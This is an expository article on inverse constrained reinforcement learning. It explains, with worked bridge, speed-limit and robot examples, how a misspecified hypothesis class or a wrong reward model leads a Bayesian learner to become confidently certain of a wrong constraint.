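# Learning constraints when the true constraint is not among the candidates

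## How a constraint is inferred from demonstrations, and what the learner takes for granted

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning is a family of methods that use records of someone doing a task safely to infer which behaviour the task forbids. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, and a designer has to write the reward down. An agent rewarded for short travel times learns to drive fast, but it does not learn to slow down near a school unless the designer writes that rule down too. Designers easily forget rules that human drivers follow without thinking. With the inverse methods, the designer instead supplies recordings of careful drivers, and an algorithm infers the rules from them.

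A demonstration is a recorded trajectory, or sequence of states (position, speed) and actions (braking, steering), from someone who does the task while obeying the rules. A constraint is a rule that forbids certain states, actions or whole trajectories. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the idea with a cartoon in which two bridges lead to a goal and a lion sits on the shorter one. The agent trains in a simulator without the lion, so it takes the short bridge. An expert who knows about the lion takes the long one. Because the expert gave up reward for no visible reason, the algorithm can infer that something forbids the short bridge.

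All of these methods search a set of candidate constraints, called the hypothesis class, that the designer fixes beforehand. If the true constraint is not in this set, which is possible, the class is misspecified, and the search still returns the best candidate in it.

### Rewards, constraints and budgets

A penalty in the reward could also keep the agent off the lion's bridge, but a penalty and a constraint can lead to different behavior when the task changes. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example in which a path through some state earns a reward of 10, a detour earns 9, and the expert always takes the detour. A learner can explain this by forbidding the state or by subtracting, say, 1.5 from the reward for entering it, and either explanation reproduces the expert's behavior. If the detour earns only 8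 in a new task, the constraint still rules out the state, but with the penalty the path through it earns 8.5, so the agent takes that path.

Inferring reward and constraint together is harder than inferring the constraint alone, because many combinations of the two explain the same demonstrations equally well. Most methods therefore take the reward as given and infer only the constraint. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) does this, and *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) still does.

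The two main forms of constraint are hard and cumulative. An agent that respects a hard constraint never enters a forbidden state or takes a forbidden action. A cumulative constraint assigns a cost c(s, a) to every state-action pair and requires that the expected sum of costs over a trajectory, usually with later steps discounted, not exceed a budget ε. If costs are never negative and ε = 0, the cumulative constraint is equivalent to a hard one, since any step with a positive cost would exceed the budget. If ε is above 0, some trajectories may exceed the budget as long as the average does not. *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2023) gives the example of an average limit of 3 units of energy per trajectory, under which one trip may use 5 units if another uses 1.

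Most papers call the cumulative form "soft". Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, instead use the word to mean that each violation carries a penalty, which lets them treat hitting a pedestrian as worse than brushing a tree branch.

### The maximum-entropy likelihood

To compare candidates, the learner needs to know how probable the demonstrations would be if a given candidate C were the true constraint. That probability is the likelihood of C. Scobee and Sastry borrowed its form from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, an older method for inferring rewards, which assumes that people favour high-reward trajectories and are otherwise as random as possible. For a trajectory ξ with total reward R(ξ):

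P(ξ | C) = exp(β × R(ξ)) / Z(C) if C allows ξ, and 0 if C forbids it.

The number β describes how closely the demonstrator pursues the reward. At β = 0 the demonstrator picks uniformly at random among the allowed trajectories, and as β grows the demonstrator approaches a perfect optimiser. Z(C), the partition function, is the sum of exp(β × R) over every trajectory that C allows. Dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

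In the bridge example, let β = 1, and let the short bridge give a reward of 2 and the long bridge a reward of 1. If neither bridge is off limits, Z = e² + e ≈ 10.1, and an expert takes the long bridge with probability 2.72 / 10.1, or about 0.27. If a constraint closes the short bridge, Z = e and that probability is 1. The probability that five independent experts all take the long bridge is therefore 0.27⁵ ≈ 0.0014 without the constraint and 1 with it. Their choices favour the constraint by a factor of about 700, without the learner having to see the lion.

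Candidates that allow every demonstration differ in likelihood only through Z, because their numerators depend on the reward and the demonstrations, which are the same for all of them. Z shrinks with every trajectory that a candidate rules out. A candidate therefore gains likelihood by forbidding things that the expert would probably have done but never did, and its likelihood drops to zero if it forbids anything the expert did even once. Because of that zero, Scobee and Sastry warn, every demonstration has to respect a constraint perfectly, or the learner may settle on a less restrictive one. Their formula is exact only when the outcomes of actions are certain. For random outcomes, later work uses a step-by-step variant with the same logic.

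Bayes' rule turns likelihoods into a posterior, the learner's probability distribution over candidates after it has seen the demonstrations D:

P(C | D) = P(D | C) × P(C) / (the sum of the same product over all candidates in the class).

P(C) is the prior, the probability of candidate C before any data. Scobee and Sastry give all candidates the same prior, so the most probable candidate is the one with the highest likelihood, which their algorithm returns. Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022), in *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the whole posterior. Their algorithm proposes a candidate (whether each state is constrained, plus the size of the penalty for a violation), computes its likelihood, and repeats this many times to sample from the posterior. The posterior represents uncertainty about the constraint. If two candidates explain the demonstrations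 about equally well, the posterior divides its probability between them, and an agent can ask for more demonstrations or plan to be safe under both.

### Which constraints the learner can choose among

Forbidding behavior that doesn't appear in the demonstrations makes the demonstrations more likely, so the learner needs some limit on the candidate constraints. Scobee and Sastry point out that if the candidates included every set of state-action pairs, the most likely constraint would always be the one that forbids everything absent from the demonstrations. If a driver happened never to travel at 43 km/h, for example, the learner would infer that 43 km/h was forbidden.

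Their own remedy is to build the constraint from small pieces, each of which forbids a single state, a single action, or anything with a particular feature. A feature is a measured property of a state or trajectory, such as "the car is in the bus lane". At each step, the algorithm adds the piece that rules out the possible trajectories with the highest total probability, without ruling out any demonstrated one. It stops when another piece would bring the predicted behaviour only marginally closer to the observed behaviour. On a 9-by-9 grid with 100 simulated demonstrations, the method found a forbidden feature, a forbidden action and forbidden states, but missed a ban on one diagonal move that the agent would hardly ever have made anyway. With recordings of 16 volunteers walking round an obstacle on the floor, it found most of the obstacle's cells but also wrongly marked three empty ones.

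Other designers define the class of candidate constraints using only hand-picked features. In one of Papadimitriou and Brown's experiments, a point moves across a plane towards a target, and the learner receives four features, two of which indicate whether the point is inside an orange or a red region. The learner infers which features are constraints and how large the penalties are. It does this well, but if the plane had contained a third dangerous region with no corresponding feature, the learner could not have singled it out with any choice of constraints and penalties.

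Geometric shapes are a more flexible choice. The designer picks a parameterization, which is a form with numbers left to fit, such as "the forbidden region is a union of three boxes", and the learner fits the corners. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes a line of work by Chou and co-authors that first divided the state space into discrete regions and later used parametric constraint functions over continuous states. Papadimitriou and Brown also have a parametric version of their method, which fixes the number of possible constraint features before the learner sees any data.

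A neural network removes most of the manual work. Anwar and colleagues train a network that takes a state and an action and returns a number near 1 if the pair is allowed and near 0 if it isn't. The product of these numbers along a trajectory replaces the yes-or-no test in the likelihood. Training alternates between teaching an agent to collect reward under the current constraint and adjusting the network to rate the expert's trajectories as more permissible than the agent's. An extra term in the training objective pushes the outputs towards 1 so that the learned constraint is no stricter than necessary. In simulation, the method taught a two-legged and a four-legged robot to stay out of the region x < −3, and the constraint learned from the four-legged robot transferred to a robot with a different body. For the transfer, the researchers gave the network only the x and y coordinates, because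 the rest of the state described the first robot's body. These coordinates were enough because the true constraint was about x.

A large network is flexible in that it can approximate almost any function of its inputs, but it cannot use information outside them. The product form also restricts it to rules that apply to each step separately. Anwar and colleagues claim only that their method learns arbitrary Markovian constraints, meaning that whether a step is allowed depends on the current state and action alone.

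### The assumption that the truth is in the class

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) state this assumption explicitly in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*. Their learner receives the reward, the expert's trajectories and a class of potential constraints "in which we assume the ground-truth constraint c* lies". Instead of the likelihood above, their method uses a game between a player that proposes constraints separating the expert from the agent and a player that trains the agent, so the assumption is not limited to the Bayesian approach. They also note that the solvers of Chou and co-authors require the constraint's parametric family to be known.

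Elsewhere the assumption that the true constraint is in the class tends to be tacit. It enters through the search, which takes a maximum or a posterior over only that class. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025), a recent method for robot control, still picks its constraint from a given set of functions of the state. In the Bayesian version, a constraint outside the class has prior probability zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so the posterior probability stays zero however many demonstrations the learner sees.

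The usual experiments do little to test the assumption that the true constraint is among the candidates. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that nobody knows the exact constraints human drivers obey, so constraints inferred from real driving data cannot be checked against the true ones. They therefore add known constraints to simulated environments and train expert agents to respect them. For the robots, these constraints are bounds on the x-coordinate. A network that receives the x-coordinate can express such a bound, so the true constraint is among the candidates, or nearly so. Success in these tests is decent evidence that the search works, but very little evidence of what happens when the designer has left the true constraint out.

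### Two kinds of doubt

A posterior measures the learner's uncertainty about which candidate is right, assuming one of them is, but not the designer's uncertainty about whether any of them is. Suppose a class has three candidates, and the demonstrations have probability 10⁻² under candidate A, 10⁻⁴ under B and 10⁻⁵ under C. With equal priors, the posterior gives A about 99%. Now suppose the probabilities are 10⁻⁴⁰, 10⁻⁴² and 10⁻⁴³, and that a fourth rule, which the designer never thought of, would have given 10⁻⁵. The posterior still gives A about 99%, because Bayes' rule divides by the total over the class, which keeps the ratios between candidates but discards how well any of them fits in absolute terms.

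The field already has good terms for the learner's uncertainty. The survey divides it into aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the environment, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too few demonstrations. Epistemic uncertainty can be hard to reduce, since, as Kim and colleagues note, demonstrations cannot distinguish two constraints that differ only in states the expert never visits. But it is uncertainty about which candidate is correct, and more varied demonstrations reduce it. Uncertainty about whether the candidate class contains the true constraint does not shrink in this way. More data can make a bad fit easier to notice, if someone checks, but it cannot add the true constraint to a class that lacks it.

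### How the truth can fall outside

The most familiar way for the true constraint to fall outside the candidates is a **missing feature**, where the constraint depends on something the learner does not observe or the designer left out. In the survey's opening example, drivers merging on a motorway leave a small gap when traffic is dense and slow and the weather is good, and a larger one when traffic is sparse and fast and the weather is bad. A learner that observes the gap and the speed but not the weather has to find one rule for both sun and rain. A bigger network with the same inputs would have the same problem.

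A class can also include every relevant feature while its candidates have the wrong shape or too few pieces. Suppose a robot's floor has two separate spills and the learner's candidates are single rectangles. If the demonstrators walk between the spills, a rectangle that covers both also covers the gap and gives those demonstrations probability zero, so the learner has to leave at least part of a spill open. If the demonstrators always walk around the outside, one rectangle over both spills fits the demonstrations, and the learner closes off the dry strip between them. The same mistake in the class can therefore make the inferred constraint too permissive or too strict, depending on where the demonstrators walked.

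Finally, the class may contain the **wrong kind of rule**, typically rules about single states when the true rule is about a total. Suppose a cleaning robot may cross at most three carpet tiles per run, and the demonstrations together cross every tile. A per-state candidate that forbids even one tile gives probability zero to the run that crossed it. Only candidates that allow every tile survive, so the robot does not learn the limit of three. Rules about order, such as a rule that the robot must empty its bin before it enters the kitchen, cause similar trouble. *ILCL* (2025), which learns constraints in temporal logic (a formal language for statements about sequence and time), classes the earlier constraint learners in its comparison as state-action, Markovian approaches. Scobee and Sastry had already listed rules that depend on history as something their method might one day handle.

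The three can overlap. A designer could repair the carpet case by adding "tiles crossed so far" to the state, which would make the rule an ordinary per-state one. The wrong kind of rule can therefore also be seen as a missing feature. The distinction is still useful because it helps the designer know what to look for.

### A driver with two speed limits

A small example shows the effect of a missing feature. A driver obeys a limit of 50 km/h on dry roads and 30 km/h on wet ones, and on each trip picks any permitted speed with equal probability. The learner receives the recorded speeds but not whether the road was wet. Its hypothesis class has one parameter, a speed limit v that applies to all roads.

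This is the maximum-entropy likelihood with β = 0. Every exponential equals 1, so Z is the length of the permitted range, from 0 to v. A recorded speed x therefore has probability density 1/v if x is at most v, and 0 if x is higher.

The model's only error is that it leaves out whether the road is wet. As the model assumes, the driver never breaks the rules and chooses uniformly among the permitted speeds, and there is no reward to get wrong. Yet no value of v matches the driver's rule. A limit of 50 permits 45 on a wet road, where the driver would never go that fast, while a limit of 30 forbids 45 on a dry road, where the driver regularly does. A limit of 40 makes both errors, since it permits 35 on a wet road and forbids 45 on a dry one.

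## Why the posterior becomes certain of a wrong constraint

No single speed limit matches the driver's rule, but Bayes' rule still ranks the limits against one another, and the ranking becomes more decisive with every recorded trip. In any class that lacks the true constraint, all of the posterior probability is still divided among the candidates, and as demonstrations accumulate, nearly all of it usually ends up on one wrong candidate.

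### How the odds between two wrong candidates grow

Take two candidates, A and B, and a set D of n independent demonstrations ξ₁ to ξₙ. Bayes' rule gives the ratio of the two posterior probabilities, and taking logarithms turns the product of likelihoods into a sum:

log [P(A | D) / P(B | D)] = log [P(A) / P(B)] + Σᵢ log [P(ξᵢ | A) / P(ξᵢ | B)]

The prior contributes a fixed amount, while the sum gains one term with every demonstration. By the law of large numbers, the average term approaches its expected value under P₀, the distribution that the demonstrators' behaviour really follows. To express that value, statisticians use the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how badly a candidate C predicts the real behaviour:

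KL(P₀, C) = the average, over trajectories ξ drawn from P₀, of log [P₀(ξ) / P(ξ | C)]

The divergence is zero if C predicts the real behaviour exactly, and positive otherwise. Subtracting one divergence from another cancels P₀, which leaves the average log ratio of the two likelihoods. So for large n,

P(A | D) / P(B | D) ≈ [P(A) / P(B)] × exp(n × [KL(P₀, B) − KL(P₀, A)])

The odds therefore grow exponentially with the number of demonstrations, at a rate equal to the gap between the two divergences. The odds for a candidate with a divergence of 5 over one with 5.2 grow as fast as the odds for one with a divergence of 0 over one with 0.2.

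For example, suppose the lion is on its bridge only on some days, and the experts can see it but the learner can't. On lion days, everyone takes the long bridge. On other days, experts follow the maximum-entropy model with β = 1 and take the long bridge 27% of the time. If the lion is there on 45% of days, about 60% of all crossings use the long bridge.

The learner has two candidates. One puts no constraint on the short bridge and predicts 27% long crossings. The other gives each crossing of the short bridge a penalty of 2 (the form of soft constraint that Papadimitriou and Brown use), which lowers its reward from 2 to 0 and raises the predicted share of long crossings to 73%. Both are wrong, because the real rule depends on the lion. The divergence is about 0.24 for the first candidate and 0.04 for the second, so the odds in favour of the penalty grow by a factor of e^0.2 per crossing.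 They reach 7 to 1 after 10 crossings, 22,000 to 1 after 50, and nearly 500 million to 1 after 100. About 70 crossings would cancel a designer's prior that favoured the unconstrained candidate by a million to one.

The pseudo-true constraint is the candidate with the smallest divergence. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, proved under general conditions that the posterior concentrates near the candidates that minimise the divergence.

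If the learner can choose any penalty, instead of only 0 or 2, the pseudo-true penalty is about 1.4. At that value the model predicts 60% long crossings, which matches the overall share exactly, although the penalty is not 1.4 on any day. Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, remark that a pseudo-true value generally has no real-life interpretation, though in some models it still gets certain averages right. An agent that relies on the pseudo-true penalty here can still come to harm. If repairs lower the reward for the long bridge from 1 to 0.5, the short bridge is worth 2 − 1.4 = 0.6 under this model, so a reward-maximising agent takes the short bridge whether or not the lion is there.

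### When no candidate wins

The posterior doesn't always concentrate on one candidate. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions it becomes confined to a set of candidates, which he called the asymptotic carrier. This set contains only the true value when the model is correct, but it can contain several candidates when the model is wrong, and the probabilities the posterior assigns them need not converge. Berk (1970), in *Consistency a Posteriori*, gave conditions under which the posterior does converge to a single candidate.

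Even when the two bridge candidates are exactly tied, the posterior can become nearly certain of one of them. Each long crossing multiplies the odds in favour of the penalty by e, and each short crossing divides them by e. If the lion shows up a little less often, so that each crossing is equally likely to be long or short, the two divergences are equal. The logarithm of the odds is then a random walk with steps of +1 and −1, and its typical distance from zero after 100 crossings is 10. In about three cases out of four, the learner is by then more than 98% sure of one of two equally wrong candidates, and which one is a matter of chance. With more data it may become just as sure of the other.

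The posterior can also stay spread out when the class of candidates is not convex, meaning that some blend of two candidates' predictions is not the prediction of any candidate. *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (Bochkina, 2022), a review, reports simulations in which this happens because a mixture of wrong candidates predicts better than the best single one. Speed limits are also a non-convex class. If half of the trips are wet, the driver's recorded speeds are an equal blend of what limits of 30 and 50 km/h predict, and no single limit predicts that blend. The posterior still settles on one limit, because a single trip at 50 km/h gives every lower limit a likelihood of zero.

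### The width of the posterior and its centre

A learner can report a credible interval, such as "the penalty is between 1.3 and 1.5 with 95% probability". If the model is correct and smooth and there are many observations, the Bernstein-von Mises theorem implies that the posterior is approximately a normal distribution centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate, and that a 95% credible interval contains the true value in about 95% of repeated datasets.

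Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, extended the theorem to models that don't contain the truth. The posterior is still approximately normal, but it narrows around the pseudo-true value, and its width can be wrong. Two quantities determine the widths, both taken at the pseudo-true value:

- H is the curvature of the average log-likelihood, which measures how quickly the fit worsens as the parameter moves away.
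- J is the variance, across real demonstrations, of the slope of the log-likelihood. It measures how much individual demonstrations disagree about which way the parameter should move.

For a single parameter, the posterior variance is 1/(nH), while the estimate's variance across datasets is J/(nH²). With several parameters, H and J are matrices, the posterior covariance is H⁻¹/n, and the estimate's covariance is H⁻¹JH⁻¹/n, known as the sandwich covariance. If the model is correct, H equals J and the two covariances are equal. If it isn't, the posterior's width still depends only on H, so it doesn't reflect how much the demonstrations actually vary.

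In an example from Kleijn and van der Vaart, the model assumes normally distributed observations with variance 1, but the real variance is σ². Then H = 1 and J = σ², so the width of the credible interval is wrong by a factor of σ. A 95% credible interval contains the mean only about 49% of the time at σ = 3, and almost always at σ = 1/2. They conclude that coverage can come arbitrarily close to 0 or 1, depending on the true distribution.

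The bridge example shows how demonstrations can produce this error. Suppose ten experts cross each day and all see the same lion or the same empty bridge, but the learner treats their crossings as independent. The variance in the number of long crossings each day is 14.3, whereas the model assumes 2.4. J is therefore about six times as large as H, and the reported interval is about 2.4 times too narrow. After 100 days, the learner reports a penalty of 1.4 ± 0.13 when the margin should be ± 0.31, and its 95% intervals contain the pseudo-true value of 1.4 only about 58% of the time.

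Correcting the width gives an interval from 1.1 to 1.7. This interval misses the truth on every day, because the right penalty is 0 on days without the lion and no finite penalty is large enough on days with it. This second error is in the interval's centre, and more data only narrows the interval around 1.4. Corrections such as tempering (which weakens the likelihood) and bagging (which averages posteriors over resampled data) can adjust the posterior's spread, but neither adds the lion to the model.

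A misspecified model can give credible intervals of the wrong width even when its posterior concentrates around the true value. In *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models*, Koers, Szabó and van der Vaart (2023) study replacing a complicated model with a normal distribution that has the correct mean and covariance. They prove that, under mild conditions, the pseudo-true value then equals the true one, although credible intervals can still be too narrow or too wide. Their motivation came from cosmology, where published estimates of the universe's expansion rate have error bars that don't overlap, and it was unclear whether the models or statistical error caused the disagreement. Inferring a constraint without a relevant feature is worse, because there is generally no reason for the pseudo-true constraint to be the true one.

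### The speed limit, worked out

The speed-limit example needs its own calculation because its likelihood is not smooth. Since each permitted speed has density 1/v, n trips with a highest recorded speed of m have likelihood v⁻ⁿ for any limit v ≥ m, and 0 for any lower limit. With a flat prior, the posterior has the same shape:

P(v | D) ∝ v⁻ⁿ for v ≥ m, and 0 for v < m

Integrating from some speed t upwards and dividing by the integral from m gives the probability that the limit is higher than t:

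P(v > t | D) = (m / t)ⁿ⁻¹

The 95% interval starts at m and ends where this probability falls to 5%, which is at m × 20^(1/(n−1)). Holding the highest recorded speed at 50 km/h isolates the effect of more trips:

| Trips | 95% interval for the limit (km/h) | Reported chance that 52 km/h is illegal | Reported chance that 45 km/h is illegal on a wet road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 to 69.7 | 30% | 0 |
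| 100 | 50 to 51.5 | 98% | 0 |
| 1000 | 50 to 50.15 | nearly 100% | 0 |
| Truth | 50 if dry, 30 if wet | 100% | 100% |

On dry roads, the learner improves as it should, and after 1000 trips its estimate is within a fraction of a kilometre per hour of the true limit. On wet roads, the true limit of 30 km/h is outside every interval. The interval can never move below 50, so the gap between its upper end and the true wet limit only shrinks from about 40 to about 20 km/h. Someone who saw only the posterior would trust the learner most after 1000 trips, even though it is exactly as wrong about wet roads then as it was after ten.

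The posterior mass gathers at the pseudo-true limit, which is the one with the smallest divergence. That limit is 50, however rare the dry trips are. Any limit below 50 has an infinite divergence because it assigns probability zero to speeds that the driver really uses. For a limit v above 50, the divergence grows like log v. Each trip multiplies the odds in favour of 50 over 60 by 60/50 = 1.2, which multiplies them by about 6 after ten trips and by about 80 million after 100.

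The posterior also becomes falsely certain faster here than in smooth models. The posterior for a smooth parameter narrows in proportion to 1/√n, so halving its width takes four times as much data. In *Semiparametric posterior limits under local asymptotic exponentiality*, Kleijn and Knapik (2012) analyse the estimation of a point where a density jumps to zero, such as the upper end of a uniform distribution. There the posterior is approximately exponential and its width shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so doubling the data halves it. Their theorem assumes a correct model, but the formula above shows the same narrowing for the misspecified speed limit.

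The misspecified Bernstein-von Mises theorems don't cover this case as they stand. Kleijn and van der Vaart's version needs the divergence to curve smoothly around its minimum, but here the divergence is infinite on one side. Brunel's *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (2026) proves versions without the usual smoothness assumptions for models with a concave log-likelihood, but still assumes the average loss is twice differentiable near its minimum.

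The width error has a counterpart for the speed limit, though. If a share d of trips is dry, speeds just below 50 occur only d times as often as they would under the model with a limit of 50, so the highest recorded speed approaches 50 more slowly than the model implies. For large n, the 95% interval then contains the pseudo-true limit of 50 with probability 1 − 0.05^d. That is 95% if every trip is dry, 78% if half of them are, and 26% if one in ten is. Once the data include a dry trip above 30, no interval of any width contains the wet limit of 30.

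### Why hard constraints end up at the loosest rule ever shown

The posterior for the speed limit depends only on the number of trips, n, and the highest speed, m. So 999 wet trips at up to 30 km/h followed by one dry trip at 50 give the same posterior as 1000 dry trips at up to 50. Just before the last trip, the posterior puts 95% probability on a limit between 30 and 30.09 and about 10⁻²²¹ on a limit of 50 or more. After it, the learner is nearly certain that the limit is about 50.

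This jump occurs because the hard-constraint likelihood is zero for any candidate that a demonstration violates. That zero rules the candidate out permanently, however high its prior probability and however well it explains the other demonstrations. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (2021), which extends the approach to random outcomes, searches by discarding every such candidate and picking the tightest of the rest.

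Suppose the true rule depends on a context z, such as wet or dry, that the learner doesn't observe. Let A(z) be the set of behaviours the true rule permits in context z. A candidate that doesn't include z permits the same set S in every context. If the demonstrators eventually show everything they may do, S must include A(z) for every context that occurs. The tightest such set is the union of all the A(z), or the smallest candidate that contains the union if no candidate matches it exactly. The learned rule therefore permits a behaviour in every context if the true rule permits it in any of them. The intersection of the A(z) would be safe everywhere, but it has probability zero as soon as someone demonstrates a behaviour outside it.

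A missing feature makes a learned hard constraint too permissive, as long as the demonstrations cover the contexts well. In the merging example from Liu and colleagues' survey, a learner that doesn't observe the weather applies the fair-weather gap in the rain. Scobee and Sastry illustrate a constraint with a car model that allows speeds up to 500 km/h and a road that limits them to 100 km/h. If the recorded trips came from several roads and the learner didn't know which road each trip was on, it would learn the highest of the roads' limits.

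This argument depends on the learner giving zero probability to speeds over the limit. Suppose instead that the learner's model allows for slips, so that on 5% of trips the driver ignores the limit and picks any speed up to 100 km/h. A trip above 30 then divides the odds of a limit of 30, compared with 50, by about 39, and a trip below 30 multiplies them by about 1.65. Since 40% of dry trips are faster than 30, the two effects balance when about 30% of trips are dry. With more dry trips than that, the posterior concentrates on 50, as before. With fewer, it concentrates on 30, which is right for wet roads but too strict for dry ones. Allowing for slips can therefore make the error go either way, depending on the mix of wet and dry trips in the recordings, but the learner becomes just as certain.

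Qiao, Liu and colleagues describe a different form of this problem in *Multi-Modal Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Demonstrations*, with several experts instead of several kinds of weather. They observe that existing algorithms typically assume a single type of expert, whereas real recordings often mix experts who respect different constraints, which makes the data hard to explain with one constraint function. The driver's recordings are a similar mixture, because the driver follows one constraint on wet roads and another on dry roads.

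Allowing for different experts helps only if the method lets their constraints differ. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) presents a method that groups unlabelled demonstrations by the experts' preferences but assumes that all experts share the same hard constraints. Given the driver's trips, such a method could group the wet trips separately and explain them by a preference for slow driving. The shared limit would still be 50 km/h, and the learner would treat 45 km/h in the rain as legal but something the driver prefers to avoid.

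### When a class that is too simple forbids too much

If demonstrations eventually cover everything that is permitted, a hard-constraint learner can't end up forbidding any of it. In practice, demonstrators leave many permitted things undone, and a learner whose candidate constraints have the wrong shape can forbid far too many of them.

Suppose a delivery robot must not stop in front of two doors in a corridor. The model predicts that if the robot were free to stop anywhere, 20% of its stops would be at door A, 20% at door B, 1% on the strip between them and 59% elsewhere. Each of the learner's candidates forbids one continuous stretch: door A, door B, or everything from A to B. The true rule forbids both doors but not the strip, so it is not among the candidates.

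Fifty demonstrations all respect the rule, and none stops on the strip, which has a 43% chance of happening. Forbidding only door A leaves stops with a total probability of 0.80, while forbidding the whole stretch leaves 0.59. Each demonstration multiplies the odds of the whole stretch over door A alone by 0.80/0.59, so after 50 demonstrations the odds are about 4 million to 1. The learner becomes practically certain that the strip is off limits because the robot never stops at either door, where it would often have stopped if allowed, and every candidate that forbids both doors also forbids the strip.

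If the class had included the true two-door rule, the posterior would have put 30% on it, and the whole-stretch rule would have been only about 2.3 times as probable. That is a sensible result after 50 demonstrations that don't test the strip, and one stop there would have settled which rule was true.

In the class without it, that same stop gives the whole stretch a probability of zero. The remaining candidates, "only door A" and "only door B", leave the same total probability of 0.80, so they fit every possible demonstration equally well. The posterior stays evenly split between them forever, a tie of the kind Berk described. One extra demonstration has moved the learner from certainty about a rule that is too strict to an even split between two rules that are each too loose. Candidates made of too few boxes behave the same way in higher dimensions.

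Kim and colleagues describe over-strictness as the typical failure of constraint learning, in which the learned constraint tends to forbid everything the expert didn't do. Their remedy is to collect demonstrations from many tasks, which works if the same constraint applies in all of them. If the constraint depends on something the learner doesn't record, each additional context can only add to the behaviours the learned rule has to permit. More varied demonstrations therefore reduce over-strictness but can also make the rule too permissive. Before pooling recordings from ten cities, a designer would need to know whether the cities have the same rules, and can't learn this from the posterior.

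### The violation probability the learner reports

An agent usually needs to know the probability that a planned trajectory violates the constraint. A Bayesian learner computes this by summing the posterior probabilities of the candidates that forbid the trajectory. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents two options for learners that use neural networks. Researchers can train one network to maximise the likelihood of the demonstrations, or infer a posterior over networks. In every case, the result depends on which candidates or functions the designer made available.

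Suppose an agent wants to arrive early and has learned the speed limit from the driver's 1000 trips. The posterior puts all of its mass on limits of 50 km/h or above, so it gives zero probability to 50 being illegal, and the agent drives at 50 in all weather. But 50 is always illegal on a wet road. If half of the agent's trips are wet, it exceeds the limit by 20 km/h on half of its trips.

The agent would still drive at 50 km/h if it were more cautious within the candidate class, for example by requiring a violation probability below one in a million or by obeying every limit with nonzero posterior probability. Only a safety margin of at least 20 km/h would protect it on wet roads, and the posterior gives no reason for a margin that large, especially after 1000 trips.

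The agent can also do worse than a system that copies the recorded behaviour. The drivers picked their speeds evenly, and half of the trips were wet. A copier that ignores the weather would draw from the recorded mix of speeds, so it would exceed 30 km/h on only 20% of wet trips. The agent that maximises reward exceeds 30 km/h on all of them, because the learned rule is too loose between 30 and 50 km/h and driving faster in that range still increases the reward.

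The real violation rate also depends on how often each context occurs after training. If the agent moves to a city where nine trips in ten are wet, it breaks the limit on 90% of its trips instead of 50%, and the reported probability is zero in both cities.

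## Errors about the reward, the demonstrator or the dynamics that are read as constraints

A learner can become certain of a false constraint even when the true one is among its candidates. It infers a constraint from the difference between what the demonstrators did and what its model predicts they would have done without one. That prediction depends on the reward, on how closely the demonstrators pursue it, and on the dynamics, meaning how actions change the state. An error in any of these changes the prediction, and the learner treats the resulting difference as evidence about the constraint.

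The maximum-entropy likelihood makes this precise. Let p be the probability that the model gives to some set of behaviours when nothing is off limits. Each demonstration that stays outside the set then multiplies the odds of "forbidden" over "allowed" by

1 / (1 − p)

The demonstrations show only whether anyone entered the set. If no one did, the strength of the evidence for a ban depends on p, the probability that the demonstrator would have entered if allowed, which the learner computes from its own reward, β and dynamics. If p is too high, the learner infers a ban where the demonstrator merely had no interest in going, and if p is too low, it can miss a real ban.

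### A driver who dislikes the short route

Suppose a driver can get to work by a short route or a long one, and both are legal. The learner's reward function values the short route 2 units above the long one, so with β = 1 the learner predicts that the driver will take the short route on 88% of trips. But the function omits the driver's dislike of the short route, perhaps because it is narrow and winding, which lowers its value by 5 units. The short route is therefore worth 3 units less than the long one to the driver, who takes it on about 5% of trips. The learner has two candidates, "the short route is forbidden" and "the short route is allowed", and the second is true, so the candidates include the true constraint.

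The chance that 20 trips include none on the short route is 0.953²⁰, or about 38%. Each of those trips multiplies the odds of "forbidden" by 1/(1 − 0.88), or about 8.4, so all 20 multiply them by about 3 × 10¹⁸. Even if the designer set the starting odds at a billion to one against a ban, the learner would end up giving the ban a probability of almost 1.

A single trip on the short route would rule out the ban. This driver takes that route about once every 21 trips. If the dislike were 10 units instead of 5, the driver would take it about once every 3,000 trips, or once in four years at two trips a day. Until then, an automated ambulance that had learned from this driver would take the long route to every emergency.

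A learner that fits a soft penalty instead of a hard ban doesn't recover in this way. As trips accumulate, its estimated penalty converges to exactly 5, which reproduces the driver's behaviour perfectly. The model then includes all of the driver's dislike, but wrongly represents it as a safety penalty.

A new task can separate a dislike from a hard ban, as in the survey's detour example. A driver who merely dislikes the short route will take it if roadworks make the long one bad enough. But no new task can separate the dislike from a soft penalty of 5, because the two have the same effect on every choice. A designer who wants to know whether the 5 units are a rule or a preference has to ask the driver or find other evidence.

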